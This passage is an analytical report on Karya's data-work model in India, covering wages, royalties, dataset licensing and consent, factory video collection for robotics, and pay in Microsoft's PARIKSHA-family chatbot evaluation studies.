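The structure prevents the founders from getting rich by cutting wages, but they could still have other reasons to compromise on pay. An organisation that has promised funders it will reach millions of people needs large contracts, and a large client can ask for lower prices.

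So far, Karya has passed on an unusually large share of what clients pay. Chopra said in an interview with Samarthya-Howard that of every $100, about $75 goes to workers and $25 covers costs. He estimated that the annotators he had met in Mumbai got a tenth or less of what clients paid. He also said that Karya breaks even on every project, but in 2023 grants paid the salaries of all 24 full-time staff. Both statements can be true if the $25 covers only a project's direct costs. In that case, a commercial firm could not simply copy the 75 per cent share, because it would have to pay its engineers and managers from sales.

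Karya received $2.1 million from the Gates Foundation two weeks after it started, and later $1 million from Google's charitable arm. Together these grants equal about 70 per cent of all the wages Karya had paid by July 2026, which shows that it is still far from covering its costs from sales. The comparison does not measure waste, since the Gates Foundation also funded paid work directly and some grants produced datasets that anyone can use for free. In March 2025 Chopra expected the staff, which had numbered 25 the year before, to reach 120 within two months and 660 within a year. He hoped that Karya would need no philanthropy "in a few years".

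Google and Microsoft are both clients and donors, so Karya could lose both income and donations if it lost the goodwill of either. TIME quoted Subhashree Dutta of The/Nudge Institute, an incubator that had supported Karya with $20,000. She did not think Karya had yet faced the hard choices between its mission and its income.

By 2023 Karya had turned down four offers of content moderation work that would have required workers to view traumatising material. Sama took on such work in Kenya, and many of its workers told TIME that it left them traumatised. Seshadri said he would rather see Karya fail than exploit people. Grants make such work easier to refuse, because a firm that depends on its next contract to pay its staff has more to lose. Keeping workers away from such material is harder in AI evaluation, because someone who tests whether a chatbot gives abusive or dangerous answers will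 have to read some of them.

### Growth in workers and wages

Karya's published totals give a rough idea of how much a typical worker has earned:

| | Workers | Total wages | Mean per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | about 30,000 | about $800,000 | $27 |
| July 2026 | over 200,000 | $4.42 million | $22 |

The mean of $22, which covers each person's whole time on the platform, is less than four and a half hours' pay at $5 an hour. It is a rough figure, partly because the 2026 total counts people whom Karya has "onboarded", some of whom may never have done a paid task. If half had done none, the others would have averaged $44. Many also joined recently and may earn more later. Earnings vary widely too, and the four workers whom Karya profiles on its website have earned between $535 and $2,762. If a small group earned hundreds of dollars each, the median worker got less than the mean.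 Karya could show what a typical worker earns by publishing the median for people who completed at least one task.

Growth has also been uneven. Karya reports paying 6.8 times as much in wages in 2025 as in 2024. It had paid about $800,000 by mid-2023, which leaves $3.62 million for the following three years. It therefore paid at most about $460,000 in 2024 and $3.2 million in 2025. The true figures must be lower, because the $3.62 million also covers late 2023 and the first half of 2026. A worker who joined at the beginning of 2024 may have waited a long time for a second project.

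Karya's targets have changed more than once. In 2023 Chopra wanted to reach 100 million Indians by 2030. In March 2025 he spoke of going from 100,000 to 1 million people over the next few years. Three months later, NITI Aayog's *Leveraging AI for Linguistic Inclusivity* (2025), a profile by the Indian government's policy think tank, put the 2030 target at seven million. Karya now sets its targets in dollars, aiming to distribute $100 million in wages in India by 2030 and to "facilitate" $1 billion worldwide, including through partners' platforms.

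The original target of reaching 100 million people was never realistic if each person was to earn a meaningful amount. Paying them $1,500 each would cost $150 billion, almost nine times the $17 billion that TIME gave as the projected size of the whole AI data sector in 2030. A wage target is also more useful than a target for the number of people reached, because an organisation can reach many people by giving each of them an afternoon's work. The DRK Foundation's profile gives an intermediate goal of reaching about two million workers in three years and paying them over $20 million, or about $10 each.

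The new target for India is still very ambitious. By July 2026 Karya had paid 4.4 per cent of the $100 million. To pay the rest by the end of 2030, it would need to average about $21 million a year, more than six times the most it could have paid in 2025. One year of 6.8-fold growth makes this conceivable, but that growth started from a very low base.

### Who the workers are now

According to Karya, its average worker is a woman in her early twenties who finished Class 11 or 12, the last two years of Indian secondary school. She typically has no formal job. Before joining, 72 per cent of workers had no income of their own. Nearly a third belong to at least one government welfare scheme, such as the rural job guarantee or public health insurance.

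"Rural poor" describes this group less well than it described the participants from Amale, who all lived in households below the poverty line. Many students and young married women have no income of their own, whether or not their families are poor. Enrolment in welfare schemes is also an imperfect measure, since some poor families never enrol. The profile doesn't give household income or the number of workers who live in villages, and either figure would be better evidence of poverty.

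The workers Karya featured in 2026 include a chemistry student who evaluates chatbot answers, a pharmacist in Kolhapur, and an electrical engineer in Mumbai with a postgraduate diploma in management, who had left her career to raise her children. None of them fits the usual picture of a poor villager. They are probably not typical, since organisations tend to feature their most impressive workers. But the villagers TIME met in 2023 also included a teacher and a college student.

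The kind of work explains part of the change. Anyone who reads Kannada fluently can record Kannada sentences, but comparing two answers about crop disease or tenancy law takes more schooling. As Karya does more evaluation, it will probably hire more educated people unless it trains the others. Karya now describes the people it serves in India as "low-income and language-marginalised", a description that covers a poor family in a city and, arguably, a graduate whose best language is Gujarati.

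Karya has been more consistent about reaching women. Its median payment to women is twice the median for men. Phone work suits women who cannot easily leave home, but *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues, 2022) found that low-income Indian women on a crowd-work platform had serious difficulty getting their families' permission to do the work. Even in households with a smartphone, women have less access to it than men, according to Chopra.

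### Too little work to go round

Karya has had far more willing workers than tasks. The villagers TIME met in Karnataka had finished every task available on their project, and when Seshadri asked whether they could handle a new one, they all said yes. Chopra said that millions of people would take the work and that Karya lacked clients.

Higher pay makes this shortage worse because it attracts more workers without creating more demand. Karya sells its data at market prices, so clients don't pay extra for the workers' higher wages. But they have no reason to buy more either, and Chopra said they give no "quality discount" to a nonprofit. They can also spend their money on other phone-based work, such as housework videos for training robots. Geo News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes one woman who earns just over $2 per hour of footage. These videos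 don't compete directly with Kannada recordings, but both depend on how much AI companies spend on data from India.

Speech data projects reach many people but are a poor source of steady income for any of them. A developer who wants software to understand a whole state needs many voices, and another hour from the same speaker adds less than an hour from a new one. Project Vaani, which built a large open dataset of Indian dialects, engaged 48,000 Karya workers. Clients can also license an existing dataset instead of commissioning a new one, which may bring past contributors royalties but creates no new work.

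The languages with the least data often have the fewest paying customers. Companies will pay for data in Hindi or Telugu, but Karya relies on philanthropy for much of its work in tribal languages. Clients also rarely pay for its work on gender bias, which depends on grants too. More grants would create more of this work, but only for as long as donors keep giving.

Evaluation could provide steadier work, because developers have to test each new model and judgements about the last one soon go out of date. But it needs fewer, more skilled people than speech collection, so Karya would have to choose more openly between reaching many people and paying a smaller number enough to make a real difference to their income. If the same $4.42 million had been divided among 50,000 people, they would have earned an average of about $88 each instead of $22, and 150,000 others would have earned nothing.

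## What makes a dataset ethically sourced

Karya markets its recordings as ethical data, and other sellers use similar labels, but nobody has agreed on what the label requires. An *ethically sourced dataset* is roughly one whose makers claim that contributors consented, got fair pay and keep defined rights. In practice the label can contain at least six separate claims:

- *Informed consent*: contributors knew what they were making and what buyers might do with it, and were free to refuse.
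- *Fair pay*: contributors earned at least some stated wage standard for the time they spent.
- *Safe content*: making the data did not harm the workers, and the finished data does not harm the people who appear in it.
- *Traceable origin*: a buyer can find out where each item came from and on what terms.
- *Rights after delivery*: contributors can still withdraw their data or earn from it once it has left their hands.
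- *Community benefit*: people who share the contributors' language, region or trade gain from the data, or at least do not lose.

A dataset can meet one of these and fail another. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 image datasets that researchers had used to test AI systems for bias, and found that only four mentioned consent. One of the four, Dollar Street, explains how it got people's consent but did not list AI development among the purposes they agreed to.

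Payment doesn't guarantee consent either. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Adrienne Williams and the sociologist Milagros Miceli describe paid tasks in which data workers upload selfies or pictures of friends and family without learning what kind of system will use them. The worker is paid, but the friends and relatives may never learn that their pictures were uploaded.

It is also hard to say how much a contributor has to understand. None of the villagers TIME met in Karnataka had heard of ChatGPT, and Karya told them that they were "teaching the computer to speak Kannada". That explanation is true, and easier to grasp than a page about neural networks. But a worker would not learn from it alone that Karya also planned to sell the recordings, which villagers had made for a tuberculosis project, to AI companies that wanted Kannada speech for other purposes.

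Keeping content safe can conflict with openness. Uli is a browser plug-in that filters online abuse in Indian languages, and its makers first released its datasets under an open licence. The Open Source Initiative's *Data Transparency in Open Source AI* reports that they have since reconsidered. Labelling abuse is exhausting work that deserves proper pay, and abusers who can read the list of flagged words can avoid using them.

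### Sony's image benchmark

Xiang and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, tried to meet most of these claims in one dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE. Developers use its photographs to test whether a finished vision system works worse for some groups of people than for others. FHIBE has 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories. About 45 per cent come from Africa, compared with 3 per cent or less in the other large image sets Xiang and colleagues examined.

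Sony bought the images through three data vendors and told them to pay everyone at least the local minimum wage, based on estimated task times. The median payment to the people in the photographs was 12 times that minimum. This multiple is hard to compare with Karya's because people could send in photographs they already had, so it depends heavily on the time assumed for choosing and describing them. The figure also excludes the annotators who outlined faces and bodies.

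Anyone in FHIBE can withdraw their images at any time and keep their payment, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as possible. This right is more useful in a test set than in training data, because later tests can leave out a withdrawn photograph, but deleting it does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

To avoid pressure on participants, Sony told vendors not to reward people for recruiting others and to limit help with sign-up to technical support. Participants also had to answer two out of three English questions correctly to show they could understand the consent forms. Karya instead recruits through local nonprofits and referrals and works in people's own languages. Sony's rules protect people better from pushy recruiters, but they would exclude most of the villagers in Karnataka.

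Fair pay may have made consent harder to secure. Some people apparently sent in other people's photographs to collect the fee, and Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images linked to 1,718 supposed subjects. Xiang and colleagues suspect some of the project's rules encouraged this. Vendors paid more for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, and because the minimum wage varied by country, people had a reason to claim they lived somewhere richer. A manual search for a random sample of 400 of the remaining subjects still found 14 whose pictures were online, and Sony removed those too.

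All this checking was expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and threw out 5,855 of them for problems with consent or copyright forms alone. The purchase price was about $30 per published image. Quality checks, lawyers and a data platform cost another $450,000, bringing the total to about $74 per published image, not counting the salaries of the 25 people who worked on the project at least part-time. GeoDE, a dataset without human subjects, cost $1.08 per image.

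At $30 each, a million images would cost $30 million before fixed costs, and developers often train on far more than a million. A test set needs only a few thousand, so ethical sourcing is much easier to afford for evaluation than for training. But FHIBE's subjects tend to stand near the camera and in the middle of the frame, and many models scored better on it than on images taken from the web. A developer who tested only on FHIBE might overestimate how well a system handles a crowded street.

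### Karya's licence and royalties

FHIBE's contributors can withdraw their data, while Karya's workers are supposed to keep earning from theirs. Sources differ on how strong this right is. Douglas (2022) writes in *The Future is Data (Cooperatives)* that Karya's *Public Data License* gives workers "perpetual ownership" of what they produce, while Chopra told Samarthya-Howard that they own the datasets "in principle". Karya's website promises royalties whenever anyone uses the data, but Chopra describes a rule that pays workers only when Karya resells the dataset. Owners can normally also refuse a buyer, and Chopra doesn't mention workers having that right. Their rights are therefore closer to a claim on future revenue than to ownership.

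Chopra's example of the rule goes like this:

1. Google pays $100 for a dataset. About $75 goes to the workers as wages and $25 covers Karya's costs.
2. Karya lists the dataset on its website, with Google's knowledge.
3. Microsoft pays $100 for the same dataset. Karya takes no cut, because the first sale already covered its costs.
4. The whole $100 goes to the people who made the dataset.

Karya divides the money by the hours each person put in:

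> worker's royalty = resale revenue × her hours ÷ all contributors' hours

If a dataset took 1,000 hours to make and Karya resells it for $5,000, someone who worked six hours gets $30. Wages depend on the number of tasks completed and royalties on the hours worked, so slower workers earn more from a resale for the same work. Two women who each record 1,287 sentences earn the same base pay, but the one who takes eight hours gets a third more in royalties than the one who takes six.

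With one resale, workers receive $175 of the $200 that the two clients pay. That is a very high share, but an exclusive sale could pay them more. Chopra says a client who wants exclusive rights pays about ten times as much. If Karya passed on 75 per cent of a $1,000 exclusive sale, workers would get $750 at once, while a $100 dataset would need seven resales to earn them more than that. Workers probably don't have this choice for now, because Chopra says almost nobody wants exclusive data in Indian languages.

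By mid-2023 Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 workers, an average of $29 each. The average worker had earned about $27 in wages, so a royalty could roughly double what someone made. But only about 13 per cent of workers had received one. The villagers TIME met had only just started and had received none. Chopra said Karya had only recently built up enough data to attract buyers for resale.

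Karya doesn't seem to have published a newer total for royalties. Its *End of the Year Report* (2024) and its impact figures for July 2026 both leave them out. If royalties had grown as fast as wages, they would have reached about $640,000 by July 2026, and Karya would have had good reason to publicize it. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* calls the payments "thin", which is probably right.

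### Why royalties are hard to run

Commercial firms would rather buy data outright than keep track of continuing claims, according to Policy Circle. Under Karya's rule, the buyer avoids most of that work because Karya keeps the records and makes the payments. But the buyer has to accept that a rival can buy the same recordings. That matters little for ordinary Kannada speech, which many developers need, but much more for expert medical judgements that might give one product an edge.

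A dataset released openly brings in no resale income. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports that Project Vaani, which covered 33 districts, ended in May 2025. Nobody has to pay Karya for a copy of the open dataset, so its 48,000 contributors have been paid their wages but can expect no royalties. They may still benefit from software that understands their dialect. Vaani could also reduce royalties on Karya's other datasets, because a client who needs dialect speech can now start with the free one.

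The accounting is even harder for trained models. A speech model may learn from tens of thousands of voices, and it is hard to measure how much each one contributed. Karya avoids this problem by counting sales of the dataset instead. But a buyer can pay once and train new models on the same recordings for years without the workers getting anything more.

An Indian committee has proposed a way around the tracing problem for copyright holders. Under the plan, described in the European Commission's *Generative AI copyright licensing one nation one license one payment framework* (2025), developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to. Owners could not opt out, but they would receive a share of revenue once a developer commercialised the system. A similar levy could in theory pay data workers too, but the proposal is not meant for them, and a villager who reads out someone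 else's sentence may hold no copyright in it.

Even a well-run royalty scheme pays each person little when a dataset has many contributors. If a company had bought Vaani for $1 million and all the money had gone to the contributors, each would have received about $21. Royalties are worth more per person when they are shared among a small group of specialists than among a large number of readers.

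### Volunteers and community licences

Unpaid volunteers make some speech datasets. On Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project, they read sentences aloud and check each other's recordings. Mozilla has long released the results under CC0, a legal tool for giving up nearly all rights in a work. Because the volunteers choose to join a public project, the case that they consented is fairly strong.

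Whether the lack of pay is a failing depends on who volunteers. A Welsh teacher who volunteers an evening to support her language is doing something similar to editing Wikipedia. A farm labourer earning 350 rupees a day can spare fewer evenings, so an unpaid project may include few poor people's voices even if it exploits nobody.

Okorie and Omino (2025) have a different worry about CC0 and other standard open licences, which often don't account for differences in power. Data from a poor community can therefore end up mainly serving well-resourced companies elsewhere. A start-up in Lagos and a large Silicon Valley company have the same right to use a CC0 dataset, but only the large company has the computers to make full use of it.

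Several groups have written licences that treat users differently or attach conditions to use:

- NOODL, from the University of Pretoria, has two tiers. Users in developing countries pay no royalties and must share what they build on similar terms, while users in the Global North have stronger sharing duties, according to the Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*.
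- The Esethu licence, first used for recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language, is meant to turn commercial fees into money for more African-language data.
- The Kaitiakitanga licence comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. It treats the broadcaster as a guardian of Māori recordings, not their owner, and expects any benefit from them to flow back to Māori.
- An Indian draft would require anyone who uses a community's dataset to contribute back and would forbid them from making it proprietary. SFLC.in's *Draft of Open Data License for Consultation* gives Telugu speech data as an example of what the draft should protect.

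These licences benefit a community, whereas Karya pays royalties to individuals. A community fund avoids thousands of tiny payments and can help people who recorded nothing, such as children who will grow up speaking the language. But somebody has to represent the community. Te Hiku Media had served Māori listeners for decades before it collected speech for AI, whereas no single body could claim to represent all Kannada speakers. One family could also dominate a local fund, much as happened in Karya's WhatsApp pilot.

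| Arrangement | Pay for contributors | Who can use the data | What comes back later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | None | Anyone | Open data in the language |
| Project Vaani | Wages | Anyone | Open data in the dialect |
| Karya's resellable datasets | Wages | Paying clients | Resale revenue, by hours worked |
| FHIBE | At least the local minimum wage | Anyone who accepts its terms | Right to withdraw images |
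| NOODL | Outside the licence | Anyone, with more duties for the Global North | Shared improvements |
| Kaitiakitanga | Outside the licence | Users with permission | Benefits for Māori |

Community licences are also largely untested. Open Future's *NOODL* (2026) describes that licence as an experiment that so far covers one dataset. Such licences will be hard to enforce, because a community group that suspects a large company of training on its recordings has the same trouble proving it as a worker who wants a royalty. A strict licence may also lead commercial buyers to choose other data. A group that mainly fears losing control of its language may accept that, but the licence won't bring in much income.

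### Is $5 an hour still too cheap?

Miceli objects that $5 an hour, even if it looks good in a village, is still very cheap for the wealthy companies that buy the data. Comparing the rate with Indian minimum wages doesn't address her objection, which is about how little these companies pay relative to their wealth.

Douglas gives figures that seem to support her. In 2022 the average Karya worker made about $4.40 per hour of work, while datasets typically sold for $60 to $140 per hour of data. The real gap is smaller, because an hour of finished speech takes several hours to record. If the recordings in the Karnataka project were as short as those in Karya's early Marathi study (about 3.6 seconds), six hours of work produced roughly 1.3 hours of audio. An hour of audio would then cost about $20 in wages, between a seventh and a third of its price.

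Karya says it does much better than that and paid workers 81 per cent of its revenue from data contracts as wages in one recent financial year. The two figures are compatible if Karya charges less than the usual price, as Douglas says it does, or if its recordings are longer.

If the 81 per cent figure is right, Karya has little room to pay more. If it gave workers the other 19 per cent and covered all its costs with grants, a $5 wage would rise to about $6.20. Any further increase would have to come from higher prices, so it is mainly up to Google, Microsoft and the other buyers to answer Miceli's objection.

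The companies that buy datasets could afford to pay workers more. Chopra cites estimates that companies already spend more than $17 billion a year on AI datasets. Karya has paid $4.42 million in wages since it began, about 0.03 per cent of that annual figure, so doubling those wages would add very little to buyers' spending. If buyers ought to raise pay when they can do so at very little cost, Miceli is right.

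The usual reply is that buyers would order less work if the price rose. A company with $1 million for wages can buy 200,000 hours at $5 or 100,000 at $10. Workers as a group earn the same amount either way but work half as many hours at the higher rate, which is better for those who get tasks. But fewer people may get any, and Karya already has far more willing workers than work. An organisation that wants to reach as many poor people as possible could reasonably prefer the lower rate if the budget really is fixed. However, an AI company that needs Kannada data and can't get it more cheaply from speakers elsewhere probably has a more flexible budget than it admits in a negotiation.

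Miceli's own remedy is for workers to organise. *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, a Noema essay she co-wrote, argues that AI ethics should make it a priority to support workers' organising across borders. Organised workers could bargain over the price directly instead of relying on Karya's founders to stay generous. Organising would be hard at Karya, though, because its workers live in every Indian state and most do only a few hours of tasks.

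### Filmed work for robots

In 2026 a public dispute broke out in India over *egocentric data*, a newer kind of video recorded by a camera on a person's head or body to show what the hands do during a task. Developers of humanoid robots want this video, and paying people to film ordinary work is cheaper than having them steer a robot through it.

Some people film themselves for a known rate of pay. Gulf News' *From kitchens to factories* reports that a woman in Chennai earns about 250 rupees an hour for recording her housework for a data company called Objectways. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava and Sigamany, 2026) reports that the staffing company Instawork pays market vendors in Bengaluru to wear cameras while they serve customers, though workers on the project complained that their pay kept changing.

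In factories, the request comes from the employer and is harder to refuse. After a video of garment workers wearing head cameras went viral in April, Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* traced it to a Pearl Global factory in Gurugram, near Delhi. Workers there told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, verbally or in writing. Visiting executives had said the cameras would track how workers spent their shifts.

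The cameras came from Egolab.AI, a start-up whose documents describe the wearers as volunteers. Its head of business operations told Scroll that the company had obtained consent "in our own way" and did not explain further. The team wrote down each camera's serial number beside a worker's ID, which made the footage easy to trace but did not establish consent.

The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 workers at this factory and another nearby. Managers, who often didn't know themselves what the videos were for, gave various explanations, including that the footage would bring in more orders or train new staff. Some tailors opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips that included their conversations.

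The workers got a carton of mango drink for wearing the cameras. Egolab offered factory owners a free report on how productive their workers were, and in a sample report it complained that 51 per cent of idle time was "socializing". The workers had no union agreement or data licence, but they could make the footage useless by taking the cameras off. They kept doing so, and the trial ended after about two weeks.

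Pay and consent vary even within one town. Policy Circle reports that at one factory in Karur, Tamil Nadu, 60 of the 200 workers wear cameras, and that one man who irons clothes there gets about 10,000 rupees a month on top of his wages. The article puts the going rate at 250 to 450 rupees an hour, but if he records for six to eight hours on 25 days a month, he gets only about 50 to 67 rupees an hour. A woman who packs aprons at a Karur factory and earns $90 a month told NPR that she had worn a camera three times and that nobody had told her why (*These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, 2026).

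The buyers are likely to pay much more than this. Scroll cites an estimate that robotics laboratories will spend $1.5 billion to $50 billion on 100 million to 1 billion hours of footage over the next two to three years. If the lower spending figure goes with the lower number of hours, and the higher with the higher, that is $15 to $50 an hour, of which the woman in Chennai would be getting 5 to 18 per cent. In factories, the owner keeps some of the money. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* summarises a Guardian investigation that found factories had been paid for taking part.

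India's IT ministry began looking into consent and privacy in this kind of data collection in May, according to OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026). India passed a data protection law in 2023, but its main consent rules do not take effect until mid-2027 and may not help much even then. Astha Kapoor, a co-founder of the Aapti Institute, told Scroll that footage of hands is not usually considered personal data, because it makes no difference to the robot whose hands they are. She argues for collective rights because any harm would fall on garment workers as a group.

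The collective argument is strong. A tailor who refuses to wear a camera protects her privacy but not her job, because a developer can buy footage of the same stitches from someone else. If she accepts, she gets the fee, but everyone in the trade bears the risk of automation. People who record Kannada, by contrast, help to build software that other Kannada speakers can use. The threat to jobs may also be distant. Kapoor doubts that robots will soon take over India's textile factories, and a tailor at Pearl Global told Scroll that a coat is much harder to sew than a shirt.

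In 2025, Karya started moving into egocentric (first-person) data and worked with Aapti on a code of conduct for data work that covers fair pay, informed consent, complaints and transparency. Under those rules, a woman who films herself ironing should know what the video is for and earn a decent wage for it. The rules do less for her neighbour, who irons for a living and was never asked about the video. To protect the neighbour too, Karya would have to give a group such as a garment workers' union some say over whether the footage is sold, and on what terms.

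## What Indian workers were paid to judge language models, and what they found

Karya's workers have judged chatbot answers in three published studies with Microsoft researchers. All three papers give piece rates, and two also give the approximate time per task. In both of those studies, the pay works out to well below the $5 an hour that Karya advertises.

### The three studies

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 language models in 10 Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language: five on health, five on money and ten on local culture. One question in Kannada was why film stars become prominent politicians in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka.

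Workers mostly compared pairs of answers on a phone. They chose the better answer or called a tie, and recorded a spoken reason of 20 to 35 seconds for each verdict. In a separate direct assessment, they scored single answers on language quality, on how well they did what the question asked, and on whether they contained *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. Three people judged every item, making 90,990 judgements in all. The job took three weeks, according to Karya's *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input*. GPT-4 judged the same items, so Watts and colleagues could compare its judgements with the workers'.

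*HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024) tested 24 models on 749 questions that cataract patients and their relatives had sent to an Indian hospital's chatbot. Many contained misspellings or mixed languages. When someone asked how long to avoid "saving" (shaving) after surgery, one model replied that the patient should not be saved for more than 15 days. Each question had a reference answer that GPT-4 had written and a doctor had approved without changes. GPT-4o scored all the models, and Karya's workers checked five models' answers to 183 of the questions. One worker rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how closely its meaning matched the reference.

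Workers had a larger role in Samiksha, which Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. Five health organisations suggested topics, and 15 workers wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One worker, who had given birth by caesarean six years earlier, asked how to prepare for a vaginal birth. Another had heard that papaya leaves help with dengue and asked if this was true. Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged the answers of three models. They compared answers in pairs and rated single answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

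### What the work paid

PARIKSHA paid 10 rupees per "datapoint". Watts and colleagues estimated that each took about five minutes, so a worker could earn about 120 rupees an hour. HEALTH-PARIKSHA paid 15 rupees for about four minutes of work, or about 225 rupees an hour. Samiksha paid 20 rupees for evaluating a response and 10 for writing a question, but Hamna and colleagues don't give task times. The table converts these rates to dollars at about 83.5 rupees to the dollar in 2024 and 86.5 in mid-2025.

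| Task | Piece rate | Stated time | Pay per hour | Time per task needed to earn $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARIKSHA, one judgement | 10 rupees | 5 min | 120 rupees ($1.44) | 1 min 26 s |
| HEALTH-PARIKSHA, one rating | 15 rupees | 4 min | 225 rupees ($2.70) | 2 min 9 s |
| Samiksha, one response evaluation | 20 rupees | Not given | Unknown | 2 min 46 s |
| Samiksha, writing one question | 10 rupees | Not given | Unknown | 1 min 23 s |

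Both 2024 papers state that Karya pays several times the Indian minimum wage. PARIKSHA paid 120 rupees an hour, 5.5 times the advisory national floor of 22 rupees. But this was only about twice Karnataka's minimum for unskilled rural work at the time, which was just under 60 rupees an hour if the state's 60 per cent rise in 2026 applied evenly. HEALTH-PARIKSHA paid nearly four times that minimum. The two rates were 29 and 54 per cent of the advertised $5.

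These are wages for time on task. If a quarter of a worker's hours were unpaid, the 120 rupees would fall to 90.

To earn $5 an hour, a PARIKSHA worker had to finish each comparison in 1 minute 26 seconds. The voice note took at least 20 seconds, which left at most 66 seconds for reading. At 250 words a minute, a common estimate for English, she could read 275 words in that time, but each of the two answers could be up to 300 words long. Reading two full-length answers and recording the note would take close to three minutes, even without stopping to think. At that pace, she would earn 200 to 220 rupees an hour. Many answers were presumably shorter, so a fast worker could sometimes have reached $5, but that can't have been typical of careful work.

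Samiksha's 20 rupees is harder to judge because it is unclear how much work it covered. For each answer, a worker gave four ratings and recorded a voice note about each one. If 20 rupees covered all of that, she would have needed to finish in under three minutes to earn $5 an hour. If each rating counted as a separate task, she earned 80 rupees per answer and could have taken 11 minutes at the same hourly rate.

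The rate for writing questions looks low however it is interpreted. Coordinators wanted realistic questions with plenty of context, and the workers revised them after feedback from Karya. Few people could write and revise a question in 83 seconds. If each question took five minutes, the workers earned 120 rupees an hour, the same as in PARIKSHA.

### Why the pay falls short of $5

The stated times may be too long. Neither 2024 paper explains where its figure came from, and "approximately 5 minutes" sounds more like an estimate than a measurement. If a PARIKSHA judgement took two minutes on average, the hourly wage was 300 rupees, or about $3.60. But the stated times could also be too short. Workers told Watts and colleagues that direct assessment took longer than comparison because they had to search online to check for hallucinations.

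Karya may also have paid bonuses that the papers leave out. It paid a 50 per cent bonus for accurate recordings in its speech project in Karnataka. The same bonus would raise PARIKSHA's wage to 180 rupees an hour and HEALTH-PARIKSHA's to about 338 rupees ($4.04).

A "datapoint" may also have been less work than it seems. In direct assessment, Watts and colleagues count the three scores for one answer as three datapoints. If a worker earned 10 rupees for each score and spent five minutes on each answer, she made 360 rupees ($4.31) an hour, or more than $5 with a 50 per cent bonus. This explanation works only for direct assessment, because each pairwise comparison counted as one datapoint, and these comparisons made up 72 per cent of the total.

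The simplest remaining explanation is that Karya paid less than $5 an hour for this work. A misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the figure, because Karya's co-founder Vivek Seshadri is one of PARIKSHA's authors and Karya approved the study. Even with a 50 per cent bonus, a worker would have had to complete a comparison every 2 minutes 9 seconds to earn $5 an hour, faster than most people could read two full-length answers. In 2025 Manu Chopra gave Karya's starting rate as a little over 450 rupees an hour. Either the rate had risen a lot by then, or it describes what fast workers earn on easier tasks.

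Karya could settle most of this by publishing the median time its app recorded for each task. The papers also don't report whether workers were paid for training and screening, how much of their work Karya rejected, or how many hours of work each person got. PARIKSHA also omits the number of workers. At five minutes per judgement, the project would have needed about 7,600 hours of work in three weeks, or about 180 people working two hours a day.

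It is also unclear how many of these judges were poor or lived in villages. Watts and colleagues write that Karya focuses on rural and marginalised communities, but they recorded only that the workers were native speakers. Samiksha does describe the 15 people who wrote its questions. They were aged 19 to 36, 11 were women, all used chatbots regularly, and all but one had been to university.

### What $5 an hour would have cost

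PARIKSHA's 90,990 judgements, at 10 rupees each, cost 909,900 rupees in wages, or about $10,900. If each judgement took five minutes, paying $5 an hour would have cost about $37,900. The difference is $27,000, or $900 for each model in the study.

The estimate depends on how long the tasks took, which is uncertain. If workers needed five minutes for all three scores on an answer, the bill at $5 an hour falls to about $30,700. If every judgement took two minutes, it falls to $15,200, and the raise would have cost $4,300. So either the workers were paid far less than advertised, or Microsoft could have made up the difference at little cost.

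Workers earned only about $164 in total for the 915 ratings in HEALTH-PARIKSHA, which covered five models' answers to 183 questions. Gumma and colleagues say they had people check only one quality of the answers, on a subset of the models and questions, because time and budget were limited. But having two more workers rate each of these answers would have added only about $330 in wages. Training, coordination and Karya's own costs are extra, and the researchers' time probably cost more than the wages and these other costs combined.

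### What people noticed that model judges missed

Watts and colleagues measured agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for the matches that two judges would get by chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two PARIKSHA workers gave the same verdict on about 70 per cent of comparisons. With three options, they would have matched about 35 per cent of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.35) ÷ 0.65, or 0.54.

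| | People with each other | People with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pairwise comparison, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Direct assessment, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Direct assessment, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |

When comparing answers about health or money, GPT-4 agreed with the workers almost as well as they agreed with each other. When rating individual answers to cultural questions, it agreed with them only half as well as they agreed with each other. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the workers' combined judgment, which is more consistent than any one person's.

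GPT-4 was also less likely than people to reject both answers. Where workers had found hallucinations in both, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for people. Picking a winner isn't always a mistake, since an answer with one wrong date is better than one that is wrong throughout. The comparison also favours people slightly, because they decided which answers contained hallucinations. But when Watts and colleagues looked at some of the ties, they found GPT-4 choosing between answers that were both gibberish. False statements that sounded confident could also mislead it.

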